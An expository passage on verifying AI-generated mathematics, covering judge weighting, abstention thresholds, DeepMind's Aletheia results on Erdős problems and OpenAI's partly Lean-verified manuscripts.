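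Shared errors can distort these weights. If judges 2 and 3 in the example accepted the same persuasive mistakes, their agreement might rise from 0.02 to 0.045. The equations would then give 0.4 for judge 1, 0.6 for judge 2 and 0.3 for judge 3, so judge 2 would rank above judge 1, the best judge, because it shares errors with judge 3. Since strong models share many errors, Weaver's weights need testing on labelled answers before anyone relies on them.

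### Abstaining when no answer passes

A search can also return nothing. As with resampling against incomplete tests, this is better when a wrong answer would be harmful and the chance of being right is low. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, returning nothing is better when the probability of being right is below c/(1 + c).

Abstaining is easy with a sound checker but rare with a lenient judge, because a large pool of samples gives the judge many chances to accept a wrong answer. If all of the model's answers to a problem are wrong, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers independently will accept at least one of eight samples 94% of the time. For a judge that accepts only 1%, the chance is 8% with eight samples but 63% with 100. To keep this risk below 5%, the false-positive rate has to be below 0.64% for eight samples and about 0.05% for 100.

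The acceptance threshold therefore has to rise with the number of samples. Nvidia's system at the 2026 IMO required 16 unanimous votes to accept a proof, and it accepted neither of its failed proofs. It submitted its best attempts anyway, which made sense because the competition doesn't penalise wrong answers.

### Gemini and the Erdős problems

Research mathematics is a hard test for these methods because it has no answer key and few expert readers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked as open in an online database of Erdős's conjectures. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they could not have read answers to every problem, so the agent first checked its own answers in ordinary language, and people read only the ones that passed.

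| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Solved at least in part by the agent, with no earlier solution found | 5 |

The self-check spared the mathematicians about 70% of the reading, but 68.5% of the answers they graded were fundamentally flawed. Nobody knows how many correct answers the check rejected. Even if it rejected none, it accepted at least 22% of the wrong ones, so a correct answer was at most about 4.6 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The check was far too unreliable to serve as the final judge, but it was worth using as a filter before expert review if the effort of reading a wrong answer was less than about 7% of the value of finding one of the 13 meaningful ones.

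The 50 answers that were correct but missed the point failed in a different way. Some problems were too easy because the database or Erdős's own papers had misstated them. More often, the agent chose the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the website's definitions. In one case it solved a non-trivial problem exactly as Erdős had published it, but outside experts then pointed out that his wording was flawed.

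Lean would also have accepted a formal proof of the misread statement. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification doesn't help with finding earlier solutions either, which was the hardest step for their experts. They had counted as many as nine new solutions before they searched the literature thoroughly. A later overview, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), gives the count as four. The experts estimated that none of the five was enough for a research paper.

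### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Later models solved much harder problems, so checking became a bigger share of the work. In August 2026, OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, but only about 45% came with Lean code, by Xena's count. *OpenAI Math Collection*, a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

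OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Formalizing the complete proof of the main theorem in Lean would have exposed the error, because Lean would have rejected the step that depended on the wrong sign.

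However, the withdrawals are weak evidence about the two groups' error rates. All three stem from a single mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a random mistake was more likely than not to fall in that group. For a fair comparison, experts would need to read a sample from each group.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't formally prove its main result. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted by Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one manuscript, the stated main result is a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra posed in 1960. Lean has not checked that proof, because the code covers only a corollary from the same paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI had never said that the code covered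 everything, but a program that only looked for accepted Lean code would have marked the whole paper as checked.
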